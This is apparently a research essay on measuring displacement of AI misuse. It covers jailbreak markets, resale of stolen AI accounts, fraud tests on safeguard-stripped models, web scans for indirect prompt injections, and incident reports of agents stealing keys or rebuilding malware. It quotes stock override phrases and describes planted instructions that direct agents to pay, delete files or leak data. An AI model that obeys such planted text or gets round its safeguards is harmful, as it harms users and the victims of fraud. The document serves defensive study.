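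A larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the police seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects. Some of the researchers had worked with the police, who redirected visitors from the seized addresses to a page the researchers ran, which let the researchers see who was still trying to reach the booters. They combined this with estimates of visits to other booters, three independent collections of attack records, and the attack counts that booters publish to attract customers.

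Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used a name almost identical to the old one, but their new sites got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent and returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. In May 2023 the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, and there was no clear change in the number of attacks.

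The attack records show that, after the first operation, customers found other ways to attack or new customers replaced them. Visits to the seized booters and their replacements, taken alone, would have suggested that the operation was a lasting success. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized booter also visited another seized one, so many customers already knew of alternatives. The two largest booters, which the police hadn't seized, kept growing at their previous rate. New small sellers accounted for the recovery, whereas in 2018 large surviving booters had taken over much of the market.

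Even the six-week fall may overstate the effect, because attacks often drop around Christmas. Two of the four sets of attack counts also fell significantly the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures. But the 2022 fall appeared in all four and was concentrated in the type of attack that booters typically sell.

After those six weeks, the result counts against the displacement prediction that closing a route will end some attempts for good. However, the operation removed only some sellers, and an attack was no harder to carry out once a customer had found a new one. A safeguard that stays in place, as a steering lock does, might have a more lasting effect. There was also some sign of deterrence. Forum members had once insisted that booters were legal, but Vu and colleagues found that this belief had largely disappeared. Two sellers openly gave up, and one of them offered its source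 code for sale.

The six weeks matter for anyone evaluating a chatbot safeguard, because a provider that compared the week before its introduction with the week after might record a large fall in attempts and miss the recovery.

### Measuring how much moved

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a formula that compares displacement with the gain from a measure. It needs counts from a protected area (R), an area to which offenders would probably move (D) and a control area that neither the measure nor the displacement affects (C). With b for before and a for after, the weighted displacement quotient is

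WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

Dividing by the control removes changes that would have happened anyway. The denominator measures how far crime fell in the protected area, and the numerator measures how far it rose or fell in the other area.

Suppose a provider strengthens its safeguards, and weekly jailbreak attempts on its chatbot fall from 1,000 to 400. Over the same period, attempts rise from 500 to 650 at a second provider and stay at 1,000 at a control provider. The quotient's numerator is the change at the second provider relative to the control, 650/1,000 − 500/1,000 = 0.15. Its denominator is the same measure for the first provider, 400/1,000 − 1,000/1,000 = −0.6. The quotient is 0.15/−0.6 = −0.25, so displacement offset a quarter of the reduction.

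If the measure worked, a quotient above zero means diffusion, one between zero and −1 means displacement offset part of the gain, and one below −1 means displacement exceeded the gain. *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives a related formula for the total net effect, the number of offences prevented. Here it is 600 − 150, or 450 attempts a week.

A project to reduce crime in rental housing in Lancashire is an example of diffusion. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 nearby, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports a quotient of 0.411, but these counts give about 0.26. Both figures indicate diffusion, but the correct one indicates considerably less.

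The quotient includes only places where attempts were counted. In the jailbreak example, the first provider lost 450 weekly attempts that did not appear at the second. The quotient of −0.25 is correct if the people making those attempts gave up. If they all moved to models running on their own computers, displacement was complete and the true quotient was −1. The two providers' counts cannot distinguish between these cases.

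The number of attempts is also a poor measure of how many people moved. One person with a script could account for all 150 extra attempts at the second provider. Someone who needed one try at the old provider and five at the new one would make displacement look five times as large as it was. Providers should count people as well as prompts, and record how many people got what they wanted.

### From criminal chatbots to jailbreaks

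Forum discussions give some idea of where people go, but not how many go there. Hughes and colleagues describe a market for "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards and often as specially trained for crime. The best known was WormGPT. Forum members asked for free access and enjoyed getting the chatbots to talk about forbidden subjects, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used them to learn hacking or build working tools. When they closed one of these products, people claiming to be its developers said it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

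Discussion of criminal chatbots declined from early 2024, and members talked more about jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. This is weak evidence of displacement, because nobody had shut customers out of criminal chatbots in general. Customers seem to have lost interest in a poor product when a better one was available for little or nothing.

Later activity looks more like displacement. After late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some recommended DeepSeek, a Chinese model which they considered less guarded. Others shared old jailbreaks for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These jailbreaks keep working because a downloaded copy doesn't change, but members found the models slower, much less useful and demanding on hardware. Jailbreaking was still a major topic in 2026,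 and the methods had become more elaborate. One required models from two companies and a separate software tool.

Members therefore tried familiar and convenient substitutes, consistent with the displacement prediction, and accepted worse ones when those failed. The posts can't show whether the total number of attempts fell, since people who give up usually stop posting. The posts may also make jailbreaking look harder than it had become, since members with a working method have reason to keep quiet.

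Attackers who lose a route can also buy a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lin and colleagues found that 212 services selling access to jailbroken models all relied on eight underlying services. The booter market was similarly concentrated, with ten suppliers receiving 97 per cent of the automated requests that Vu and colleagues recorded. Closing a shared supplier could interrupt many sellers at once, until they found another.

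### Stolen accounts

Some people avoid a provider's account checks by using somebody else's account. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then bypassed the services' safeguards and resold access, with detailed instructions for making forbidden content such as sexual images of celebrities.

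The group divided the work: creators built the tools, providers adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and users made the images. The users therefore didn't need to find a credential or invent a jailbreak. Because the accounts were stolen, their owners were billed and the owners' names appeared in the model company's records, so checking customers' identities would have done little to deter the users.

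Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members speculated about who had been identified and blamed one another. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to inform on fellow members, and one email described a service with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft later named four defendants, who it believes are in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

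Microsoft takes the reaction as evidence of a strong deterrent effect on members. The quarrels do suggest that members felt at risk, but the company gives no figures for abuse before and after the seizure and doesn't say where the users went. Based on the booter cases, a simple check would be whether the same service reappeared under another name and how many customers followed it.

Trade in access to models continued after the seizure. Hughes and colleagues found an active market in accounts for the main chatbots, along with requests for help in evading bans. Many buyers wanted a cheap premium account because they kept reaching their usage limits, so the trade isn't limited to stolen accounts, and much of it is unrelated to safeguards. In 2026 the researchers noticed a marked increase in scams, often by sellers who pretended to offer access to Claude. These scams make the substitute more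 expensive. If half the sellers take the money and deliver nothing, a working $20 account costs a careless buyer $40 on average.

### Are safeguards pointless if anyone can download a model?

Users blocked by a commercial chatbot's safeguards will switch to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed only if they know about this option, are able to run the model, and find it good enough to be worth the trouble. People sometimes argue that chatbot safeguards accomplish nothing because a determined user can make this switch, but that would be true only if blocked users met all three conditions.

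*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of how useful such models are for fraud. Researchers gave 14 models requests about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. Each conversation had 12 prompts covering six stages, from planning the operation to expanding it. They ran 20,088 evaluations, and another model graded the responses from 1 to 6, using criteria developed with police and policy experts. A grade of 4 for usability meant a criminal could use the material immediately.

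Only 5.6 per cent of all responses reached that level. For the two models retrained to remove their safeguards, the figure was 22.5 per cent. When the researchers disguised the purpose of the requests, the average predicted grade was 3.26 for one of the retrained models, a small version of Llama, and 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This gives the sceptics some support. A fraudster who had to switch to a stripped model would have got ready-to-use text in about one of every four or five responses, compared with one in 18 across all the models. Forum members still complained that offline models were much worse, probably because they wanted them for different tasks. A small model can write a passable message to a lonely person, but it may be useless for a difficult piece of code. Safeguards therefore protect least against crimes for which a weak model is good enough.

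The institute also graded how much hard-to-find information each response contained, and the stripped models had a much smaller advantage on this measure. They reached grade 4 in 10.7 per cent of responses, compared with 7.5 per cent overall. Mistral Medium, which had not been stripped, had the highest predicted average. Someone looking for information might therefore do better with a commercial model that has weak safeguards than with a small downloaded model that has none.

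These tests were text-only and used simple jailbreaks, and the researchers relied on experts to judge what a web search would have found. Nobody tried the material on victims. The two stripped models were small, and developers have since released much stronger open-weight models, so the loss of quality has probably shrunk for anyone able to run or rent one.

Whether an attacker switches to a substitute depends on how much they would still gain after the extra costs. Suppose using a model stripped of its safeguards costs an extra $50 in time and rented computing, and its output is worth 20 per cent less. A fraudster who would have made $1,000 with the commercial chatbot now makes $750, and will probably switch unless another method pays better. Someone who would have paid $5 for a forbidden story will give up. If there are nine such people for every fraudster, the safeguard ends 90 per cent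 of the attempts at this kind of misuse but prevents hardly any of the fraud. Attempts can therefore fall much more than harm does, because the people who switch are those with the most to gain.

Some people will persist despite almost any difficulty. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that communities trading child sexual abuse images retrain image models themselves to get around restrictions. Against such groups, safeguards on a commercial product do little more than deny them the most convenient tool. Pushing these groups towards downloaded models also means that providers can no longer monitor them.

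The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from early 2026, when Grok made sexualised pictures easy to produce. People could already buy such pictures for about a dollar each or make them with other software, yet Grok produced millions of extra images within days. Publicity contributed to this, and not all the images were sexualised. Still, it is hard to believe that the existing market had been meeting demand on that scale. A small amount of effort or expense had evidently been enough to stop most of these users.

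Safeguards on commercial models are worth having even though people can get around them. They should prevent a large share of casual harassment and misuse out of curiosity, a smaller share of profitable fraud, and very little misuse by highly motivated people who can run their own models.

### Who could measure movement between providers

Hughes and colleagues studied forum posts, and Microsoft studied the communications of one group. Neither could count attempts at several providers before and after one of them changed its safeguards. The data for such a count probably exist, but different organisations hold them.

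| Data | Who holds them | What they could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly refusals, warnings and bans, with the dates of changes to safeguards | Each model provider | A fall at one provider and a rise at another | One person with several accounts |
| Customers who switch from one model to another | Companies that sell access to many models through one account | The same person moving after a refusal | Customers who deal with providers directly |
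| Downloads of models without safeguards | Websites that host model files | Growing interest in running models privately | Whether anyone uses them, and for what |
| Prices of jailbreaks, accounts and fake pictures | Researchers who monitor forums, and the police | How expensive the substitutes have become | Private sales |
| Visits to services that have closed | Whoever controls the seized web address | How many customers return, and for how long | Where they go next, unless that site has closed too |

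An evaluation would start with a safeguard that one provider introduced on a known date and its competitors didn't. It would need weekly counts of attempts for several months beforehand, to allow for trends and holidays, and for at least three months afterwards, since displaced booter attacks took about six weeks to return. Providers would also have to agree on what counts as an attempt, because their figures can't be combined if one records every refused prompt and another records only banned accounts.

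Choosing a control is harder than the earlier example suggests. Another popular chatbot is a bad choice, because blocked users may go there. A better control would be a kind of forbidden request that the new safeguard doesn't affect and that attracts different people.

Counts alone still couldn't show whether the people who left one provider were the same people who arrived at another. To find out, providers could compare scrambled versions of the phone numbers or payment cards attached to banned accounts, which would reveal matches without exchanging full customer lists. They would need a legal basis, and might not want competitors to know how many users they ban. The method would also fail for stolen accounts like those that Storm-2139 sold, because the phone numbers and cards would belong to the victims.

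## What scans of the web have found

Anyone can search the public web for indirect prompt injections, because the attacker has to leave the text where a model will read it. Jailbreak attempts on a chatbot can be counted only by its provider. In 2026 two research teams searched large archives of web pages for injections, and several security companies reported what they had found on live sites. Their results are relevant to the predictions about motive, reuse and opportunity, but not to the one about displacement, because nobody compared the web before and after an attack route closed.

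### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The pages came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, search engines that scan internet addresses directly and so reach servers that no web page links to.

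Researchers searched web pages for phrases used in prompt injection, because running a machine-learning detector on every page would have cost too much. They collected wordings such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers, industry reports and known attacks, then swapped in synonyms to produce a list of 3,963 phrases. The search returned 31,206 matches. Many came from tutorials, news stories and code samples about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and judged whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, and rejected 57 per cent of the matches from Common Crawl.

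The researchers didn't apply this check to just over half of the confirmed injections (7,887), which were in HTTP headers. A server sends these lines along with a page, and browsers don't display them. The researchers accepted every match there as real, which is probably safe, since most of these headers had names such as X-AI or X-LLM. But a product that converts pages to plain text before passing them to its model will drop the headers, so many of these instructions may never reach a model.

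Injections were also very rare. Common Crawl had 12,075 of them on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The researchers found the other 1,757 hosts by searching Censys and Shodan for the injection phrases themselves, so those hosts can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

### Who wrote the instructions, and why

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by what the text seemed meant to achieve.

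| Aim | Researchers' label | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model's work | Offensive | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Improving a reputation | Offensive | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Obtaining data | Offensive | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |
| Protecting data | Defensive | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
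| Identifying bots | Defensive | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
| General override | Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |

An injection could have more than one label, so the rows add up to 20,249 and can't be read as shares of a whole. The host counts overlap even more. Disruption and data protection add up to 3,659 hosts, but there were only 2,042 in total, so at least 1,617 had both. On most hosts, then, the "offensive" text came with an effort to protect content. A site owner who tells visiting agents to return random numbers probably wants to spoil a scraper's data, which could reasonably be called either an attack or a defence.

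The placement of the injections also fits a protective motive. Site operators had placed 78.4 per cent of them in their own content. Another 20.1 per cent were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.4 per cent were in comments and similar contributions from users. These figures cover all the aims together, so they are only a rough test of any one motive. Still, attackers who hide instructions in other people's websites seem to be uncommon.

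Attempts to steal data or cause damage were rare. Thirteen injections were written to extract data, nine of them targeting the system prompt and four targeting other secrets. Another 157, on 24 hosts, contained destructive or similar commands, such as a command to delete a database table. Promotional injections were much more common and included 48 meant to make a model recommend a job candidate.

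These findings fit the motive prediction well, but none of the categories covers payments, the most direct way to make money from an agent. This gap may be due to the phrase search.

### Fifty-four templates

To measure reuse, Khodayari and colleagues grouped texts that shared most of their words into templates, so a request for a story about a tiger and a request for a story about a unicorn counted as the same template. They found 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95 per cent of the injections and 144 appeared only once.

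This may be weaker support for the reuse prediction than it looks, because an operator who adds one line to a site's page layout can produce a thousand injections without copying anybody. The number of hosts better indicates how many people chose a template.

| What the template tells the model | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given topic | 1,463 | 2 |
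| Send the user to another website | 1,262 | 1 |
| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 5 |
| Return a fixed string indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,018 |

Even a count of hosts can overstate how many people used a template. The fixed-string template appeared on 1,018 hosts and the X-LLM header on 1,017. These are probably the same servers, and a single operator or a widely copied settings file could account for nearly all of them. The random-number template, found on 373 hosts, is better evidence that separate people used the same text, although those hosts may also have fewer than 373 owners.

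The reuse prediction is that attackers will stick to techniques that already work, but most of these injections rarely work. The researchers gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 per cent. Compliance was highest, at 8 per cent, when small models read the page as plain text. When models read the raw server response, which keeps the clues that a line is hidden, they complied in only 0.2 per cent of trials. But about a quarter of those trials gave no usable answer, mostly because the input was too long, which partly explains the low rate.

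| Models | Trials | Followed the injection | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

In six trials the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The overall rate is close to the 1 per cent assumed earlier for planted payment instructions, but this does little to support that assumption. These models were summarising pages and had no tools, and a model that follows an instruction to write nonsense may still refuse to send money to a stranger.

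Work-averse attackers keep using an old exploit because it is still profitable. Someone who plants an instruction to annoy scrapers earns nothing from it and rarely learns whether it worked, so a failed instruction can stay up for years. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection. However, the researchers traced only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so they missed any that had been removed before then. When they revisited the injections in ordinary page content in January 2026, about a third were gone.

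### Google's repeated scan

In April 2026 Google published a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain two to three billion pages. Its researchers also began with familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged in the document, and people reviewed the results.

Scans of the web have found prompt injections used for pranks, guidance for AI summaries and promotion, as well as attempts to keep agents away and to obtain or destroy data. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes a prank that told AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Some of the guidance was harmless, such as a request to add useful context to a summary. One site tried to lure agents to a page that would never finish loading. An elaborate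 promotional text seemed to come from automated marketing software, which could spread one template to many customers' sites.

Google counted only data theft and destruction as malicious. Some pages contained instructions for agents to collect passwords and send them to an email address, and others contained instructions to delete every file on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and attributed most of what it found to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. An experiment may not count as an attempted attack if the person running it would never use a stolen password, but a scan can't reliably distinguish that person from an unskilled thief.

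Google did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. This is better evidence for the reuse prediction than the count of templates is. A phrase search may miss an attack that nobody has described, but it should be good at finding copies of a published one. If criminals had been pasting those prompts into web pages, Google would probably have noticed, but they might have used them in emails, which the scan didn't cover.

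Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. One operator adding a line to every page of a large site could also have caused it. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work. The profit condition implies the same, but three months of figures without counts are weak support for it.

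### Sites that ask agents for money

Security companies have found attacks that involve payments, which are mostly missing from the archive searches. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes twelve cases on live websites, four of which involve payments. One was a hidden comment with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through a PayPal link. The other three were meant to get agents to make a donation, buy running shoes or subscribe to a paid plan.

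The PayPal and donation texts at least named accounts that somebody could collect from, which an attack made for money requires. The $5,000 demand still looks amateurish, because PayPal can identify the account holder and few people would overlook losing that much money.

The cryptocurrency sites found by Zscaler, which Mascellino reported, seem more like planned theft. SC Media reports that Zscaler linked the person behind one campaign to ten code repositories for malicious sites. The sites carried requests for agents to make small payments, for instance to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis. Small sums attract less attention, cryptocurrency is hard to recover, and ten versions of one scheme take little more work than one. A second campaign tried and failed to make AI models treat a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, as the real site.

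Unit 42 also reported its first case of an injection aimed at software that checks advertisements. A page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to make the checker approve it. The seller labelled the layers in the code and used invisible characters, letters from other alphabets, encoded text and several languages. This is more effort than the reuse prediction implies, although the tricks were already known and the seller seems simply to have tried all of them. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in real use.

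The most common aims in Unit 42's detections were irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), destroying data (14.2 per cent) and getting past content checks (9.5 per cent). The share for destroying data fits the motive prediction least well. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, the 157 command injections made up only 1 per cent. The two samples also differ on concealment: 37.8 per cent of Unit 42's injections were in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues found 87 per cent of theirs hidden. Unit 42 doesn't say how many injections its percentages are based on, and its detections come from a company that looks for malicious sites, so neither sample gives a reliable share for destructive aims. Some of the destructive text is also another form of protection. On one page, commands to wipe the file system and crash the machine accompanied an attempt to stop AI systems from extracting data.

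In April, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which reports ten more injections on live sites. Their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. These reports show that people attempt such attacks, but companies choose cases to show a range of dangers, so we can't infer how common payment attacks are from the fact that they make up four of the twelve cases.

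### Injection tools for sale

By mid-2026, sellers on closed criminal forums were offering software that writes prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, starting at about $150 a month. Cybersecurity Dive and Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, covered the tools in August, but both relied on Proofpoint, so they add no independent evidence.

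The calendar tool is the most worrying of these. It hides instructions in what looks like a meeting agenda, directing the agent to upload data and then delete the instructions. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant may summarise one before the recipient has seen it. The PDF tool seems less mature. One sample included a demand for all the user's spreadsheets, but Proofpoint concedes that an agent might not process that part of the file as the seller intends.

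Hughes and colleagues had found no practical discussion of such attacks on the forums they studied, so the lack of discussion was a poor guide to the advertisements that followed. The advertisements don't by themselves show that anyone has attempted an attack. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doesn't report how many people have paid for them. The low price also suggests that the injections don't reliably bring in much money. Proofpoint thinks criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well.

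The tools fit the opportunity prediction, since three of the four produce messages or files that a workplace assistant might read. They also add an instruction to an otherwise familiar lure, as expected if the buyers already send phishing emails.

### Which sites have injections

The archive searches provide much weaker evidence on opportunity. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular sites, and the highest concentration on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Rates were high even on some popular sites for job listings, web hosting and shopping, but low on banking and air travel sites. The researchers suggest that attackers may be targeting sites where they can make money.

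But site operators wrote most of the text themselves, so these rates mainly show who plants injections, while the opportunity prediction is about which products read them. The operator of a shopping site might hide text to influence purchasing agents, search tools or a competitor's price scraper, and the reward would be different for each.

The wording of an injection sometimes suggests its target. Khodayari and colleagues judged that the injections seeking data or trying to run commands were mostly aimed at customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records and internal systems. Instructions meant for scrapers were much more modest. The prediction implies this pattern, but the finding depends on the researchers' reading of the text, and there were only 13 attempts to obtain data.

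The campaigns Zscaler found offer more direct evidence. SC Media reports that the attacker filled pages with popular search terms, such as "DeBank Login", to raise their search ranking. The attacker evidently expected to make more money if more agents visited. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to know how many agents visited each page and what those agents could do, and neither archive search recorded this.

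### What a search for phrases misses

Both archive searches started from phrases that researchers already associated with prompt injection. This makes people who copy a well-known phrase easier to find than people who write something new, so the results will overstate how much attackers reuse phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the injections they found tell the model to drop its current task, but many of their search phrases were ways of saying that, so the choice of phrases partly explains the figure. Forcepoint's cases don't provide an independent check, because Forcepoint also searched for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

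This bias probably affects the evidence about motives too. The PayPal comment that Unit 42 found contained only instructions to visit a link, send the money and confirm. In the same report, visible text on a fake betting site recommended the site as the only trusted source. Neither text needed to mention earlier instructions, so a phrase search could easily miss both. Someone annoyed by scrapers may well paste in the famous sentence about ignoring previous instructions, while a thief who wants an agent to pay can write something that looks like an ordinary checkout step. The lack of payment instructions among the 15,387 injections is therefore weak evidence that few people plant them.

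Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss instructions that are disguised, written in languages other than English or placed inside images, and they treat their total as a lower bound. A site can also show its hidden text only to particular AI agents and send a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl, and a careful thief has good reason to set up a site this way.

Many injections will never appear on a public page. Google left social media for a separate study, which doesn't seem to have been published yet. Web scans also miss email, private documents, pages behind a login and messages written for one company. Masnick and Moody's *prompt injection*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, includes an August 2026 case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in US court filings and, when caught, hid more. The motive was fairly ordinary, but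 a scan of web pages probably wouldn't have found the text.

Prolific authors can skew results on other platforms too. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) analysed posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reported injection rates of 18.85 per cent in a first sample and 10.07 per cent in a larger one. Keane attributes the difference to the timing of the samples and the activity of one account. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the paper's counts of 4,209 injections among 47,735 items give a rate of 8.8 per cent, not 10.07. A rate that depends so much on one account can't show what most authors do.

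### A sample that would remove the bias

A better study would choose pages at random before anyone looked for injections. Taking one page from each of the 24.8 million hosts would leave about a fiftieth of the addresses that Khodayari and colleagues searched, few enough that a small language model might read them all. The model would flag any text meant for a machine, whatever its wording, and people would check what it flagged. Sampling by host would also stop one large site from dominating the results, although researchers would still need to group hosts with the same operator.

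The model would miss some injections, so people would also have to read a large random sample of the pages it had passed. If a sample of n pages contains no injections, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The phrase search found injections on one page in 124,000, so to show that the model's miss rate was no higher than that, reviewers would need to read about 372,000 passed pages and find no injections. Sampling more heavily from pages with hidden text or payment links would reduce the work, provided the researchers kept some ordinary pages in the sample and weighted the results to match the web as a whole.

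Two independent searches could also give an estimate of the total. If one finds n₁ injections, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the total is roughly

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose a phrase search finds 100 injections, a search for hidden text finds 80, and 20 appear in both. The estimate is 400, although the two searches found only 160 between them. The formula assumes that injections found by one search are no easier than others to find with the second. Crude injections are probably easy to find both ways, which would make the estimate too low.

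Researchers would fetch each page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as a common AI agent, to catch sites that show agents different content. They would repeat the study every few months with the same rules and publish counts as well as percentages. They would also record how often agents visit each page, because an instruction matters more when many purchasing agents read it.

Email requires a different sample. Providers could run the same detector on a random selection of the messages their assistants open and publish only totals, which would protect privacy better than giving the messages to outsiders. Independent researchers could add mailboxes to the decoy assistants suggested earlier. These mailboxes would attract mass mailings but few attacks written for a particular company, because those attackers choose their victim first. To learn about targeted attacks, researchers would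 need companies to share suspicious messages that reached their assistants, including failed attacks.

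## What incident reports show

A scan of the web can find an instruction planted for an AI agent, but it seldom reveals who wrote it or whether anyone lost money. Incident reports start from an offender caught by a company or a victim who suffered a loss, so they are better evidence about motives and methods. They are less reliable for judging how common an attack is, because a case appears only after someone has noticed, investigated and chosen to publish it.

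### How cases get into the record

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report has nine case studies of influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), six of weapons work, and one in its section on scams. This selection greatly affects the mix, so the counts don't show how often people use Claude, Anthropic's model, for each purpose.

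Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, come closer to a count. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse, and matched 13,873 actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so an account that an automatic filter stopped after two prompts probably isn't among them.

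OpenAI publishes case studies of accounts it has banned, as in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Gemini, Google's research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps companies after break-ins. Microsoft reports on incidents its security teams have investigated, whether or not AI played a part. Public collections, such as the AI Incident Database, rely on published reports that people submit and editors review.

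| Source | Who appears | What leads to an entry | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, case studies | Users of Claude | A detection tool, a partner's tip or public information, then an investigation and a decision to publish | Typical offenders |
| Guru and colleagues | Accounts banned from March 2025 to March 2026 | A ban and enough detail to classify | Scammers, propagandists, people stopped early |
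| OpenAI | Groups of accounts using its models | A ban and a decision to publish | People who use only other models |
| Google | Users of Gemini, attackers of Mandiant's clients, tools that researchers find | An investigation | Attackers of victims who never call for help |
| Microsoft | Attackers in the incidents it investigates | A suspected break-in | People whom automatic defences turned away |
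| Public databases | Anyone in a published report | A submission that an editor accepts | Anyone whose victim kept quiet |

### Six cases

Five of the cases below come from Anthropic's September report, because it gives the most detail about targets and methods.

**Extortion.** Anthropic banned several groups of users whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Others broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Members also stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted some of it on a public website to press for a ransom. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid. The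 attackers ran their AI agents on a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks, which shifted some of their costs to the victim. One member claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

**Theft through an AI company's test system.** A Russian-speaking group had been robbing hotel booking and financial technology firms, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of data it took from one of them. The group then turned to the AI industry. It put malicious instructions into a vendor's automated evaluation system, which revealed its credentials, including the vendor's keys for several companies' models. The group used those keys to attack about thirty AI companies in four days, with small variations on one method. It wanted an unreleased Claude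 model and tried more than a dozen ways to reach it, but all failed.

This case most resembles the attack on an agent described earlier. The vendor was a real victim, though Anthropic does not say how much it lost. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether a model followed the instructions or the test system ran them as code. Anthropic states more clearly that several attackers used prompt injection to steal access keys from services that resell or repackage AI models.

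In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, getting into at least 14 of 42 targets. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then published a search service that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen AI keys, so the largest computing bills went to the keys' owners.

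**Espionage.** A Russian group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, an established state hacking operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them connected with Ukraine or its drone suppliers. It stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the complete development software for a drone's vision system. To reach some of its targets, the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The group had to pay for several custom tools and a network of servers, and nothing suggests it expected revenue.

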